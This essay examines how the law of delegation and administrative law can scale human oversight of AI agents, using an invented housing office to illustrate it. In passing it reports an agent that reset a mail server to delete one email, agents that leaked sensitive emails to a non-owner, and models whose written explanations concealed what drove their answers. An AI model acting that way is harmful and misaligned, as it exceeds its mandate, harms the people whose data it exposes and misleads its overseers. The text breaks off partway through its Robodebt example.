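# Scaling human oversight duties to the authority delegated to AI agents

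## What the law of delegation is and why it is applied to AI agents

The law of delegation governs when one person or institution may use another's power, on what terms, and who answers for the result. Most of it falls under agency law and administrative law. Agency law covers dealings in which one person acts for another, such as a broker selling a client's house. Administrative law covers government, where a legislature gives powers to a public agency and the agency gives some of them to its officials. Legal scholars were already asking in the 1990s whether software could count as somebody's agent. The question has become practical now that companies sell AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through several steps and take actions with effects outside the system, such as paying, refusing, writing or deleting.

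Anyone who deploys an AI agent has to decide how closely people should supervise it. A common answer is to keep a "human in the loop", which usually means that a person must approve each action before it takes effect. In a hypothetical city housing office that pays grants for home repairs, one AI agent drafts replies to routine letters, which a clerk reads and sends. Another decides grant claims, and its refusals can leave people living under leaking roofs. Requiring a separate approval for every action is excessive for the drafting agent, because the clerk already reads every letter and a bad draft wastes only a minute. The same rule is too weak for the deciding agent, because an employee who sees only a name and a recommended refusal can approve it without opening the file. The applicant then gets no reasons and has no one to turn to who can change the decision. The agents need different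 oversight because the office has given them different amounts of authority, and lawyers have been writing rules about delegated authority for centuries.

### Agency law and administrative law

In the United States, the usual starting point for agency law is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that courts and legislatures treat as authoritative. It says that agency arises when one person, the principal, shows that another is to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other agrees. Lawyers call the second person the agent, but "delegate" is clearer when AI agents are also being discussed, and it covers officials too. The delegate must be loyal to the principal, stay within the authority the principal gave, and follow lawful instructions. The principal bears the consequences of the delegate's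 actions. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that agency law lets people act through others and also keeps them from escaping liability by doing so.

Whether a delegate's act binds the principal depends on the delegate's authority, which can be actual or apparent. Both kinds require a reasonable belief based on something the principal said or did, as Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains. Actual authority is power the principal gave the delegate, who reasonably believes that the principal wants the act. Apparent authority is power that an outsider reasonably believes the delegate has.

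Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a business owner whose sales software mistakenly sells a product for half its value. A human salesman who did the same against orders would have no actual authority for the sale, because he could not reasonably believe that the owner wanted it. But a customer who found him behind the owner's counter quoting prices might still hold the owner to the sale, because the salesman had apparent authority. Apparent authority can outlast the job, so if the owner dismisses the salesman without telling anyone, customers who still reasonably believe he works there can hold the owner to the salesman's promises.

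Apparent authority is fairly easy to apply to machines because it depends on what the principal did and what the outsider believed. Actual authority is harder to apply because it depends on what the delegate believed, and Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that what an AI agent "believes" is both hard to determine and controversial. In practice, the principal's written limits and technical permissions have to substitute for that belief.

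In administrative law, the principal is a legislature, which acts on behalf of the public. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes the American version. Congress often creates an expert agency because it cannot master a specialised field itself, and it lets the agency make rules, investigate and decide cases. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be very explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. The agency must consider the evidence on record, give its reasons, and let people comment beforehand on new rules that would affect them. Judges then check whether the agency did these things, even when they cannot tell whether its decision was right.

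### The rule that a delegate may not delegate

Both fields share a Latin maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare*, which means that a delegate may not delegate. It bars subdelegation, the passing on of delegated power to someone or something else. Kreft's *Non Potest Delegari* describes an 1815 English case, *Catlin v. Bell*, in which a woman gave a ship's master a consignment of hats to sell in the West Indies. He found no buyers there and passed the hats to another person to sell in Caracas, where an earthquake destroyed them. He may well have thought Caracas was the better market, but the court ruled against him because the woman had placed a special confidence in him and he had no right to hand her goods to anyone else.

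The maxim against subdelegation never covered every task. In *Delegata Potestas Non Potest Delegari*, Duff and Whiteside (1929) found that judges in the old cases applied it where the principal had relied on the delegate's "judgment and discretion". Discretion is room to choose between outcomes that the governing rules all permit. No general rule prevented a substitute from performing "mere ministerial acts", which need no such choice. Joseph Story, the American judge whose 1839 treatise gave the maxim much of its later influence, also allowed subdelegation where the principal had expressly permitted it, where the job could not lawfully be done otherwise, or where trade custom or the parties' own understanding supported it. Duff and Whiteside remarked that, with exceptions that large, the maxim amounts to saying that a delegate may not pass power on unless there is some reason why he should.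 That might settle little more than who has to prove the reason. The modern Restatement keeps roughly the same rule, allowing a delegate to appoint a sub-delegate only with actual or apparent authority to do so.

For software, the exception matters more than the rule. If the invented housing office uses a program to multiply a builder's estimate by a fixed percentage, the program performs a ministerial act, as a calculator would, and the office needs no special permission to use it. But an AI agent that decides whether a leak is "urgent" is doing something the old judges would have called judgement if a human had done it.

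Medieval commentators on Roman and church law devised the maxim only to stop judges who held delegated jurisdiction from passing their cases to others. The English judge Edward Coke used it in that sense when he denied that the Court of Exchequer could send certain knighthood cases to roving commissioners. He probably also relied on Bracton, a medieval treatise on English law, whose printed text from 1569 onward appeared to contain the same rule. Duff and Whiteside report that this was a misprint of *non* for *nec*, the word in the good manuscripts. The correct sentence means that the king cannot delegate jurisdiction in a way that gives up his own primary power. A 1753 collection of maxims spread the Latin phrase, and treatise writers then applied it to delegates of every kind.

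So one of the supposed sources for the ban on subdelegation was actually about retained control, which is the principal's power to instruct, review, block, reverse and revoke after delegating. This rule is arguably more useful than the ban to someone deploying an AI agent, who has already decided to delegate and needs to know which powers to keep.

In the United States, the maxim also became part of constitutional law. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court declared that Congress cannot delegate legislative power to the President, but upheld the tariff law being challenged. By Kreft's account, only one statute has ever failed the "intelligible principle" test, in two cases in 1935. In June 2025 the Court again upheld a broad grant of power, which allowed the setting of telecommunications carriers' contributions. Kreft wants the Court to revive the ban and thinks it has lacked the courage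 to enforce it. This history can equally be read as a sign that large governments cannot work without delegation, and that judges have found it easier to ask what guidance came with a power than to forbid its delegation.

### Software as an instrument

None of these rules makes an AI agent a delegate in law. Under section 1.04 of the Restatement, a principal or agent must be a person, meaning an individual, an organisation, a government body or some other entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. A comment on the section applies this to software: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." On this view, a housing office that uses an AI agent to decide claims has decided them itself, using the agent as a tool.

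Kolt points out that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule later, and that the Restatement's drafters cited a single article in support while passing over earlier scholars who disagreed. Scholars remain divided, with some arguing that a machine that does a human agent's job should get the same legal treatment, and others that agency law would only complicate matters. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in the second camp, objects that a principal is not liable for acts beyond a delegate's actual or apparent authority, so the doctrine would stop helping once a system had escaped its user's control. An intermediate proposal treats agency as a matter of degree, with a stronger case for applying the doctrine as the system's autonomy grows.

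A recent American ruling came close to the instrument view, though it applied an anti-hacking statute rather than agency law. In March 2026 a federal district court barred the AI company Perplexity from letting its browser agent, the Assistant, shop on Amazon for users. In August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order, reasoning that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, "with the help of the Assistant". As Wu explains in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (2026), the judges relied on the fact that the Assistant worked through the browser on the user's own machine. They did not decide what would follow if the provider had more control over the agent. Providers increasingly run agents on their own servers, so the precedent may cover a shrinking share of cases.

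For now, the law of delegation binds the people and organisations around an AI agent, and serves as a model for how to design and regulate the agent itself. Kolt uses it as a model, as do Desai and Riedl.

### How far the analogy holds

Kolt defends the analogy by arguing that people who use AI agents face the problems that employers and clients have always had. The delegate knows things the principal does not, and it may serve someone else's interests or pass the work on. The principal's instructions also have gaps. Kolt's example is a test that the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman proposed, in which a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. The user does not specify which platform to use, which goods to sell, or what kinds of marketing are not allowed. A human delegate given these instructions has to work out reasonably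 what the principal wants, and sometimes has to ask.

Kolt argues that the analogy does not extend to remedies. Pay and penalties influence motives, but an AI agent often does harm because it is not competent at an unfamiliar task. Supervision is difficult when a system acts unexpectedly and faster than anyone can follow. Citing Crootof, Kaminski and Price, Kolt adds that it is somewhat circular to ask humans to check a system built to outperform them. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they would have similar weaknesses. Even dismissal becomes disruptive once an organisation depends on the agent. These arguments concern how the remedies work and do not measure how often they fail. The argument about speed is also weaker where decisions can be delayed, as when a housing office holds its agent's refusals for a week.

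Desai and Riedl start from much the same problems but are more optimistic. They treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid" and look for engineering that meets it. Their main tool is the API, the interface through which one program asks another to do something. A cashier whose employer forbids large refunds can still open the till, but an AI agent that can reach the payment system only through an API cannot pay more than the API accepts, however it interprets its instructions. They also propose value alignment, the training that steers a model away from unwanted outputs and actions, but concede that computer scientists have yet to make it address loyalty and conflicts of interest.

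They are right that a hard technical limit is stronger than a threat of dismissal, but it works only if somebody can state it in advance as a permission. Their own example of the half-price sale shows the problem, because the software had permission to sell. A wrongly refused repair grant is even harder to prevent this way, because there is no payment for the API to block.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, reject the analogy at an earlier point. Agency law assumes one principal and one delegate, but an AI agent's conduct is the joint product of the company that trained the model, the host that runs it, the developer who gave it tools and instructions, and the user, who cannot see most of what the others did. Cheong and colleagues also argue that a human delegate's duties presuppose "organic judgment", the capacity to sense a risk and stop to consult.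 In a machine, somebody has to foresee the need for caution and build it in. Some of their evidence concerns reliability and may date quickly, such as a finding that the amount of computation a model used on the same coding task varied up to thirtyfold between runs. Their point about the number of parties involved will not date in that way, because better models will still have trainers, hosts and developers.

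Caputo's administrative model has an advantage here because it does not require the overseer to understand the work. Courts that cannot judge an agency's science can still insist on reasons and a full record. Caputo suggests demanding reasons from AI systems too, and thinks techniques such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could give more assurance than human officials provide. Caputo is writing about AI systems that help govern AI, for instance by proposing risk thresholds, but the argument applies to any delegate that knows more than its supervisor.

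Evidence collected by Cheong and colleagues casts doubt on that suggestion. Courts require an agency's true reasons, not plausible ones it made up afterwards. In one experiment the researchers cite, models wrote plausible explanations that never mentioned what had influenced their answers, such as the position of the correct option in the examples they had seen. A reviewer who reads only the explanation would miss this. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law often does not fit. Narrow grants of power, a complete record, and a chance for the affected person to reply look the safest parts to borrow, because they need no insight into the model's workings.

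### What the old rules assume about a delegate

Judges and legislators wrote these rules with people in mind. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier, anonymous version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, cites Cohen (2019) for the point that a delegate's duties of loyalty presuppose personal relationships, mutual intelligibility and "human rhythms" of interaction. Four assumptions in particular need testing before anyone applies these rules to AI agents.

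A court or an employer can punish a human delegate. Someone who cheats a principal can lose money, reputation, a licence or freedom, so principals can leave people unwatched most of the time. An AI agent has none of these to lose. Programming it to care about its own money would not help. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, quoted by Kolt, observes that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to solve. Any penalty has to fall on a person or a company, and it deters only if they can change what the agent does.

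Human delegates also work slowly. An official who misreads a rule makes a handful of mistakes before a colleague or an angry applicant notices, and the principal's power to step in depends on that slowness. Kolt quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that if a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that nobody can intervene before it has finished, its users had better be quite sure they gave it the purpose they really desire. In the hypothetical housing office, an AI agent that misread the rule in the same way could refuse every pending claim in one morning.

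Principals leave much of what they want unsaid. A clerk told to get rid of an email would not wreck the mail system to do it, but Cheong and colleagues cite an AI agent that reset an entire mail server to delete one message. The rule that delegates must reasonably infer what the principal wants works because people share a great deal of background. Testing is needed to find out how much of that background a given model shares, and whoever writes the agent's mandate, the document or setting that states what it may do, cannot take it for granted.

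Finally, the shipmaster in *Catlin v. Bell* was one man, whom the owner of the hats chose and could later find and sue. A ban on passing power to strangers makes sense only if the owner trusted a particular person. An AI agent, by contrast, may run as a thousand copies, and its behaviour may change overnight when the provider updates the model. It may also fail to recognise its own principal. In another case that Cheong and colleagues cite, AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing Social Security numbers, bank details and medical records after someone who was not their owner said the request was urgent.

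## Measuring how much authority an agent holds

Matching oversight to authority first requires measuring how much authority an agent has. American constitutional law has the clearest rule on the subject, which is that a legislature must give more guidance when it delegates more power.

In *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), Justice Scalia wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the acceptable degree of agency discretion "varies according to the scope of the power congressionally conferred". The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air quality standards that are "requisite to protect the public health", with "an adequate margin of safety". A trucking association, other companies and three states argued that this gave the agency no intelligible principle to follow, because ozone and particulate matter do some harm at any level above zero and the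 Act did not say how much harm was too much. The Court rejected that argument and upheld the Act.

Scalia illustrated this with grain elevators, the buildings where dealers store grain. The Act exempts "country elevators" from some pollution rules, and he said that Congress need not give the EPA any direction on how to define the term, but must provide "substantial guidance" on air standards that affect the whole national economy. A poor ozone standard affects far more businesses and people than a poor definition of a country elevator. The Court repeated the rule and the contrast in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), its ruling on telecommunications carriers' contributions.

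The rule requires more guidance as the delegated power grows, but it doesn't specify how much. In *Whitman*, the U.S. Supreme Court added that it had never demanded a "determinate criterion", even for sweeping schemes. It had once upheld a wartime law for recovering "excess profits" that did not say how much profit was excessive. The rule covers guidance that a legislature gives in advance, so applying it to the supervision of AI agents is an extension. The reason for the rule still applies, because a mistake by a delegate with wide powers hurts more people.

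*Whitman* also helps show what to measure. The Court said that an agency could not fix an unconstitutional grant of power by choosing to use only part of it. The question was how much power Congress had granted, which the agency's "voluntary self-denial" did not change. Similarly, an AI agent with permission to delete records has that power even if it has never deleted one.

### Seven features of a grant of power

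The Court did not explain how to measure the scope of a power. *Dimensions of Delegation* (Coglianese, 2019) proposes a way to do so, starting from a puzzle in the case law. The only statute to fail the intelligible-principle test was the National Industrial Recovery Act, in 1935, which let the President approve codes of "fair competition" for any industry. The usual explanation, that the Act gave the President no real standard to follow, is hard to reconcile with the 166-word statement of policy that opened the Act. It is also hard to reconcile with the Court's later decisions upholding laws that look just as vague, including one that let officials fix prices at levels they considered "generally fair and equitable".

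Coglianese argues that the Recovery Act combined vague guidance with very broad reach. The codes it authorized could cover every industry and almost any business practice, breaking them was a crime, and the President did not have to follow normal administrative procedure. Coglianese compares measuring delegated authority to checking a carry-on bag against an airline's size limit, which specifies height, width and depth because no single measurement shows whether a bag will fit.

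The full list has seven features. The range of targets, the range of actions and the sanctions make up the extent of the power. The guiding principle and the required process make up the degree of constraint. The other two are the nature of the power, such as making rules or enforcing them, and its duration. Coglianese plots extent against constraint and argues that the Constitution forbids only grants of very great power with very slight constraint.

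This account fits the cases, but only one Act falls in the forbidden range, so other combinations of features might fit them equally well. Coglianese also doubts that the Court has followed anything close to a linear scale.

The list still helps correct the habit of measuring only discretion. The housing office's letter-drafting agent has a great deal of discretion, since it can phrase a reply in thousands of ways, but hardly any power, because a clerk reads and sends each letter. Suppose the office also had a program that reclaimed a grant whenever a database showed a change of address. That program would have no discretion, but it could take money from a family that had done nothing wrong. Anyone who measured only discretion would supervise the drafting agent more closely than the program.

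Some of these features matter differently when the delegate is a machine. In constitutional law, the first question is what kind of power is being delegated, and a law that only lets officials enforce existing rules raises no delegation problem. But a decision that only applies existing rules can still harm someone, such as a household that loses a grant. Software also blurs the line between deciding cases and making rules, because when one AI agent handles every claim, its interpretation of "urgent" becomes the rule for the whole city.

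Coglianese gives duration little weight because the Supreme Court struck down the National Industrial Recovery Act even though it was due to expire after two years. Duration deserves more weight for an agent that decides thousands of cases a week, since an end date limits how many decisions the agent can make before someone has to review it again.

A numerical limit can be a misleading measure of authority. The challengers in *Consumers' Research* argued that Congress had to cap how much the regulator could collect from carriers. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that a law allowing it to collect up to $5 trillion would pass this test yet leave its power practically unlimited. The actual statute set no number but told the regulator to raise a "sufficient" amount for specified services, which ruled out raising much more than they cost. A $10 million ceiling on an agent's authority to spend on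 home repairs would likewise leave that authority practically unlimited.

### The housing office's agent

In this worked example, the housing office and all its details are invented. The office's deciding agent handles 2,000 claims a week. Of these, 300 end in a refusal or the recovery of money already paid, 100 in payments above $2,000, and 1,600 in smaller payments. The table describes the agent's authority before the office has arranged any oversight.

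| Feature | Question about an AI agent | The housing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | Does it make rules, decide cases, or carry out other people's decisions? | It decides cases and carries out its own decisions. |
| Range of targets | Whom can it affect? | Any household in the city that applies for a grant or has received one. |
| Range of actions | What can it do to them? | Pay, refuse and recover money. |
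| Sanctions | How much harm can its most severe action do? | A family may have to live under a leaking roof, or repay money it has already spent. |
| Guiding principle | How much do its instructions leave open? | It must fund "urgent" repairs, and nobody has defined the word. |
| Required process | What must it do before it acts? | Log the decision. It need not give reasons or hear from the applicant. |
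| Duration | How long can it act, and how often, before someone must renew its authority? | There is no end date, and it makes 104,000 decisions a year. |

In Coglianese's terms, this agent has narrow targets and few actions, but little constrains how it acts within those limits. The office could reduce the agent's authority by taking away its power to recover money, which narrows the extent of that authority, or by defining "urgent", which adds constraint.

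A single rating for the whole agent would hide large differences between its decisions. The 300 refusals and recoveries are only 15 per cent of the work, but they are the decisions in which a household loses something. A wrong small payment costs the city $2,000 at most, but an error repeated across all 1,600 small payments could cost up to $3.2 million in a week. The office should therefore measure each kind of decision separately, and consider both the harm from a single error and the total harm if it is repeated.

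Coglianese's list also leaves out whether anyone can undo the action, because it was designed to test statutes. The city can ask for an overpayment back but may not get it. If the city wrongly refuses a family's claim and corrects the mistake in spring, the family has still spent the winter under a leaking roof.

### What autonomy scales leave out

Engineers usually grade machines by autonomy instead. Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment, and the car industry later adopted levels of driving automation, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that the user plays:

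1. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time.
3. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent takes the lead.
4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for a consequential action.
5. An observer can read the activity logs and switch the agent off, but has no other way to intervene.

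The label "consultant" has opposite meanings on two autonomy scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scale with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, in which the consultant is the AI and contributes only when a person calls on it. In the newer scale, the consultant is the person, and the agent takes the initiative. The phrase "consultant-level autonomy" in a purchasing contract could therefore mean either.

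Feng and colleagues point out that an agent can have a high level of autonomy and very little power. An agent that can use only a calculator may run in the background all day with nobody watching, while an agent with many tools may stop often to ask its user what to do. Feng and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the gap between levels. A level 4 agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as a level 5 agent that can earn money without approval.

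*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the five levels and adds that higher levels "demand correspondingly more rigorous governance controls". By that rule alone, the calculator agent would need stricter controls than an agent that asks its user many questions and can delete the user's files.

The advice is also close to circular. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. A high level already means that the user does little supervising, so the level cannot show how much supervision the agent needs. They treat autonomy as a design choice, which suggests that it would be better to measure the agent's power first and then choose the user's role.

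Their proposed test of autonomy has a related weakness. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help. If the agent scores too low, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes. The amount of help it needed determines its autonomy level. But an agent may need help because its developers built it to ask, or because it is bad at the job. An incompetent agent that never consults anybody could fail the early rounds and receive a low autonomy level, even though it acts alone in deployment.

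### Canada's points system

Canada's federal government has a more ambitious measure. Since April 2019 its departments have had to assess automated decision systems with a scored questionnaire, and officials have repeatedly revised the questions and scoring, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. The May 2026 version, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Data accounts for up to 55 points, the system's impact on people and the environment for 52, the project for 22, the system for 17, the algorithm for 15, and the type of decision for 8. The points a system receives add up to its raw impact score.

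Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, meaning consultation and safeguards such as audit trails and a way to appeal. If a department earns less than 80 per cent of these points, they have no effect. If it earns 80 per cent or more, it deducts 15 per cent from its raw impact score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level:

| Level | Impact | Percentage of maximum score |
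|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25 |
| II | Moderate | 26–50 |
| III | High | 51–75 |
| IV | Very high | 76–100 |

Higher levels bring stricter duties, including more human involvement in decisions.

Suppose the invented housing office used this questionnaire and its agent had a raw impact score of 90. That is 53.3 per cent of the maximum of 169, which puts the agent at Level III. If the office earned 61 of the 77 mitigation points, or 79.2 per cent, the agent would stay at that level. One more point would bring mitigation to 80.5 per cent and trigger the deduction. The impact score would then fall to 76.5, or 45.3 per cent, and the agent would drop to Level II even though its power over applicants had not changed.

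The example shows the drawback of combining power and safeguards in one number. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) similarly criticizes a model with a "Raw impact score" and a "Mitigation score", which are Canada's terms, and finds it unclear how the two combine. Safeguards reduce risk, and it is reasonable to give departments credit for them. But someone deciding how much human control an agent needs should see the raw score first, because otherwise a department could qualify for lighter oversight through good paperwork.

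The weights also show that the questionnaire measures more than authority. Officials set the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others, and the use of personal data raised the total, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Two agents with identical power to refuse a grant could therefore score differently because one reads personal files. That makes sense for a general risk assessment, but 8 points for the decision and 55 for the data is the wrong balance for a measure of authority. The impact questions partly make up for this by covering how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them, two factors that Coglianese's list omits.

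Scores from different years are hard to compare. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions worth 126 points and 34 mitigation questions worth 46. Its one question about the system carried no points, but that subject is now worth 17. A system for managing the workload in employment insurance scored 30 points and was placed in Level I, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. A system for reducing the backlog scored only 27 but was placed in Level II, according to a separate set of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. The departments probably used versions with different maximum scores.

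The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question, which is hard to defend. If the housing office did not know the answers behind 6 of its 90 points, its score would fall to 84, or 49.7 per cent, and the agent would drop from Level III to Level II. Because departments answer the questions themselves, the instruction gives them an incentive not to find out. It also has the most effect on new and poorly understood systems.

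There are some protections. A department must complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, when it should know more. It must publish the final result and may have to produce documents to support its answers. But the instruction on unknown answers is not limited to the first draft. The opposite rule, giving an unknown answer the highest score until somebody finds out the real one, would be better. This would sometimes overstate the risk, but the department would then have a reason to investigate and correct the error.

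### Formal and real authority

All of these measures start from what an agent is permitted to do. An agent that only makes recommendations would score low on most of them, because a person makes the decision. Whether that low score is right depends on what the person does with the recommendation.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a subordinate proposes a project to a principal, who can always overrule the proposal. The principal has probability *E* of learning enough to judge the options, and the subordinate has probability *e*. An informed principal picks the project they prefer. An uninformed principal does better to accept the subordinate's proposal, as long as their interests overlap enough, because a blind choice would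 probably turn out worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority when only the subordinate is informed, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose the invented housing office makes an officer sign each of the 300 weekly refusals and recoveries, but the officer has time to study only 30 files. Then *E* is 0.1. If the agent has examined every file, *e* is 1, and the agent has real authority over 90 per cent of these decisions, or 270 a week, although on paper it decides none of them. Telling the officer to be more careful may not help, because in the model an officer who has not read the file has no better option than to sign. Aghion and Tirole identify overload and urgency as conditions that shift real authority downwards.

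The model was built for people, and two of its assumptions are doubtful for AI agents. It assumes that a subordinate who has learned nothing prefers to admit it, because a random project could turn out badly for both sides. An AI agent may make a confident recommendation anyway, so the officer may be signing something that nobody has good grounds for. The model also assumes that giving up control has a benefit, because subordinates work harder to gather information when the boss is less likely to overrule them. An AI agent has no obvious need for that encouragement, so what the housing office mainly gains when the officer signs without reading is the officer's time.

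The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took a similar view of real authority in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had turned down a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

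EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU held that SCHUFA's calculation of a consumer's credit score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that the bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score was too low. The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. OQ, the loan applicant, could not then demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the lender could not give her one because it did not have the details.

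The ruling prohibits such scoring unless an exception applies, such as a law that authorises it and provides safeguards. It does not define "strongly", and the case concerned a score that one company passed to another. An office that runs its own agent holds both the recommendation and the final decision, so the same gap may not arise. In *Consumers' Research*, the US Supreme Court took a more formal approach, accepting a private administrator's role partly because the regulator could revise the administrator's figures.

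The European approach is more informative for measuring authority, because people may have the right to revise a recommendation and never use it. The simplest check is to count how often the final decision follows the recommendation, but a high rate is ambiguous, since officers may agree because the agent is usually right. The housing office should also record how many files its officers study before they sign. When it decides how much oversight the agent needs, it should count refusals and recoveries that officers signed without studying the file as the agent's own decisions.

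## Deciding what may not be delegated at all

An organisation could supervise an AI agent more closely as its authority grows, but existing law requires a person to make some decisions, however good the supervision. Lawmakers and governments have applied this requirement to decisions that involve discretion, decisions that go against the person affected, and decisions to use lethal force.

Two arguments support barring AI agents from making certain decisions. The competence argument is that a machine would decide worse than a person. The legitimacy argument is that some decisions should come from a person who can hear an objection and answer for the result, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. For example, an opinion poll that predicted every result perfectly still could not replace an election, because the choice belongs to the voters.

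The competence argument weakens as systems improve, and it can eventually reverse. If an AI agent makes fewer errors than the officers it could replace, reserving the decision for officers harms applicants. The legitimacy argument does not depend on error rates, but it often proves less than its supporters want. It shows that a person must answer for how an organisation uses its power, but this does not require a person to decide every case, since ministers already answer for thousands of decisions they never see.

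### Discretion

Under Germany's general rule, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (Lexmea, *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*), an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither *Ermessen* nor *Beurteilungsspielraum*. *Ermessen* is freedom to choose the outcome, such as whether to close a restaurant that has broken a hygiene rule. *Beurteilungsspielraum* is latitude in judging whether the facts meet a legal condition, such as whether an examination answer deserves a pass.

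Finland adopted a similar rule in legislation that took effect on 1 May 2023. At Traficom, the transport and communications agency, an official must decide any matter that needs further investigation or individual assessment, and the system may decide the rest. PRH, the patent and registration office, explains that an officer can also first settle the points that need individual consideration and then let the system complete the decision.

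Both laws exist partly because ordinary software cannot weigh a circumstance that nobody wrote into its rules. The Finnish government limited its proposal to "rule-based" automation, as Hirvonen (2023) notes, and Traficom does not use learning AI for automated decisions. But today's AI agents can weigh individual circumstances. For example, an agent could read in an applicant's letter that the leak is above the bed of a child with asthma, and treat the claim as more serious. If software's inability to do this were the only reason for the rule, legislators should drop it for any agent that passes a good test of this skill.

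The legitimacy argument for the rule is stronger. When a program applies fixed rules, legislators and officials have already made the choices, and anyone can ask them to defend those choices. When an AI agent weighs circumstances that no rule covers, it makes a choice that no official has considered. The German requirement of a legal provision suggests a partial remedy. Legislators could in principle pass a statute giving a particular discretionary decision to an AI agent, and the public would then know whom to blame.

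A rule that reserves judgement for people is difficult to apply, because someone has to notice which cases need judgement. Suppose a housing office defined an "urgent" repair as one that stops water entering a room where somebody sleeps. A simple program could apply that definition, but it would reject a disabled applicant whose only usable toilet is under the leak. A system that refers unusual cases to an official has to recognise them first, which takes some of the same judgement.

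German law also treats fewer decisions as discretionary than an ordinary reader might expect. German courts usually review an authority's reading of a vague statutory term in full, and they allow latitude (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) only in special fields such as examinations. The authority might therefore have no legal latitude in applying the word "urgent", in which case section 35a would not stop a machine from applying it if another provision allowed automation. The Finnish test is more likely to require an official, because it depends on whether the matter needs individual consideration.

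It may be better to draw the boundary at setting standards. *To boldly go where AI must not go alone* proposes "non-delegable junctures", which are stages of expert work that people should keep "regardless of agent capability" because people write the standards that define good work there. The paper's example is research that sorts texts into categories, where people keep control of refining the codebook that defines the categories. In the housing office, the equivalent task is defining "urgent". The office would also need someone who could make exceptions, because any definition will eventually meet a case that nobody foresaw.

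### Granting and refusing

California limits who can make health insurance decisions that go against the patient. Health insurers review doctors' requests for treatment and can turn down those they consider medically unnecessary. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage*, which took effect in 2025, an insurer's staff may approve a request, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may deny or modify it on grounds of medical necessity. The bill's supporters in the California State Senate also included delay, since a patient who waits months may be no better off than one who is refused.

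The case for the law in *SB 1120* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, is that the data used to train AI models often contain bias and that the models' reasoning is often impossible to follow. The analysis still describes the models as far more accurate and reliable than humans. The bill passed the state Senate by 37 votes to 0. Its sponsor, the California Medical Association, represents about 50,000 physicians, who have an interest in making refusals slower and in reserving them for their own profession. That interest may help explain why the law protects a doctor's role so firmly, though it does not make the law wrong.

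Texas and Arizona passed comparable laws in 2025. Texas's SB 815 forbids using an automated system to make an adverse determination, even in part. Arizona's HB 2175 requires a medical director to review each denial individually and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The Arizona wording lets the doctor start from a machine's recommendation, so the machine could in effect decide most cases if the doctor seldom disagreed. The Texas wording prohibits this, but to enforce it a regulator would have to find out how much the system's output had influenced the doctor.

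The competence argument for this boundary is that a wrong refusal can harm a patient's health, whereas a wrong approval costs the insurer money. Wrong refusals are also harder to find, because many people who receive one never complain. The legitimacy argument is that someone about to lose something has a right to be given reasons and to reach a person who can change the decision.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known example of what can go wrong. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts that the Department of Human Services designed it to recover overpaid welfare benefits and relied heavily on income averaging. This method took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging gives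 her A$500 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden income while she was claiming benefits.

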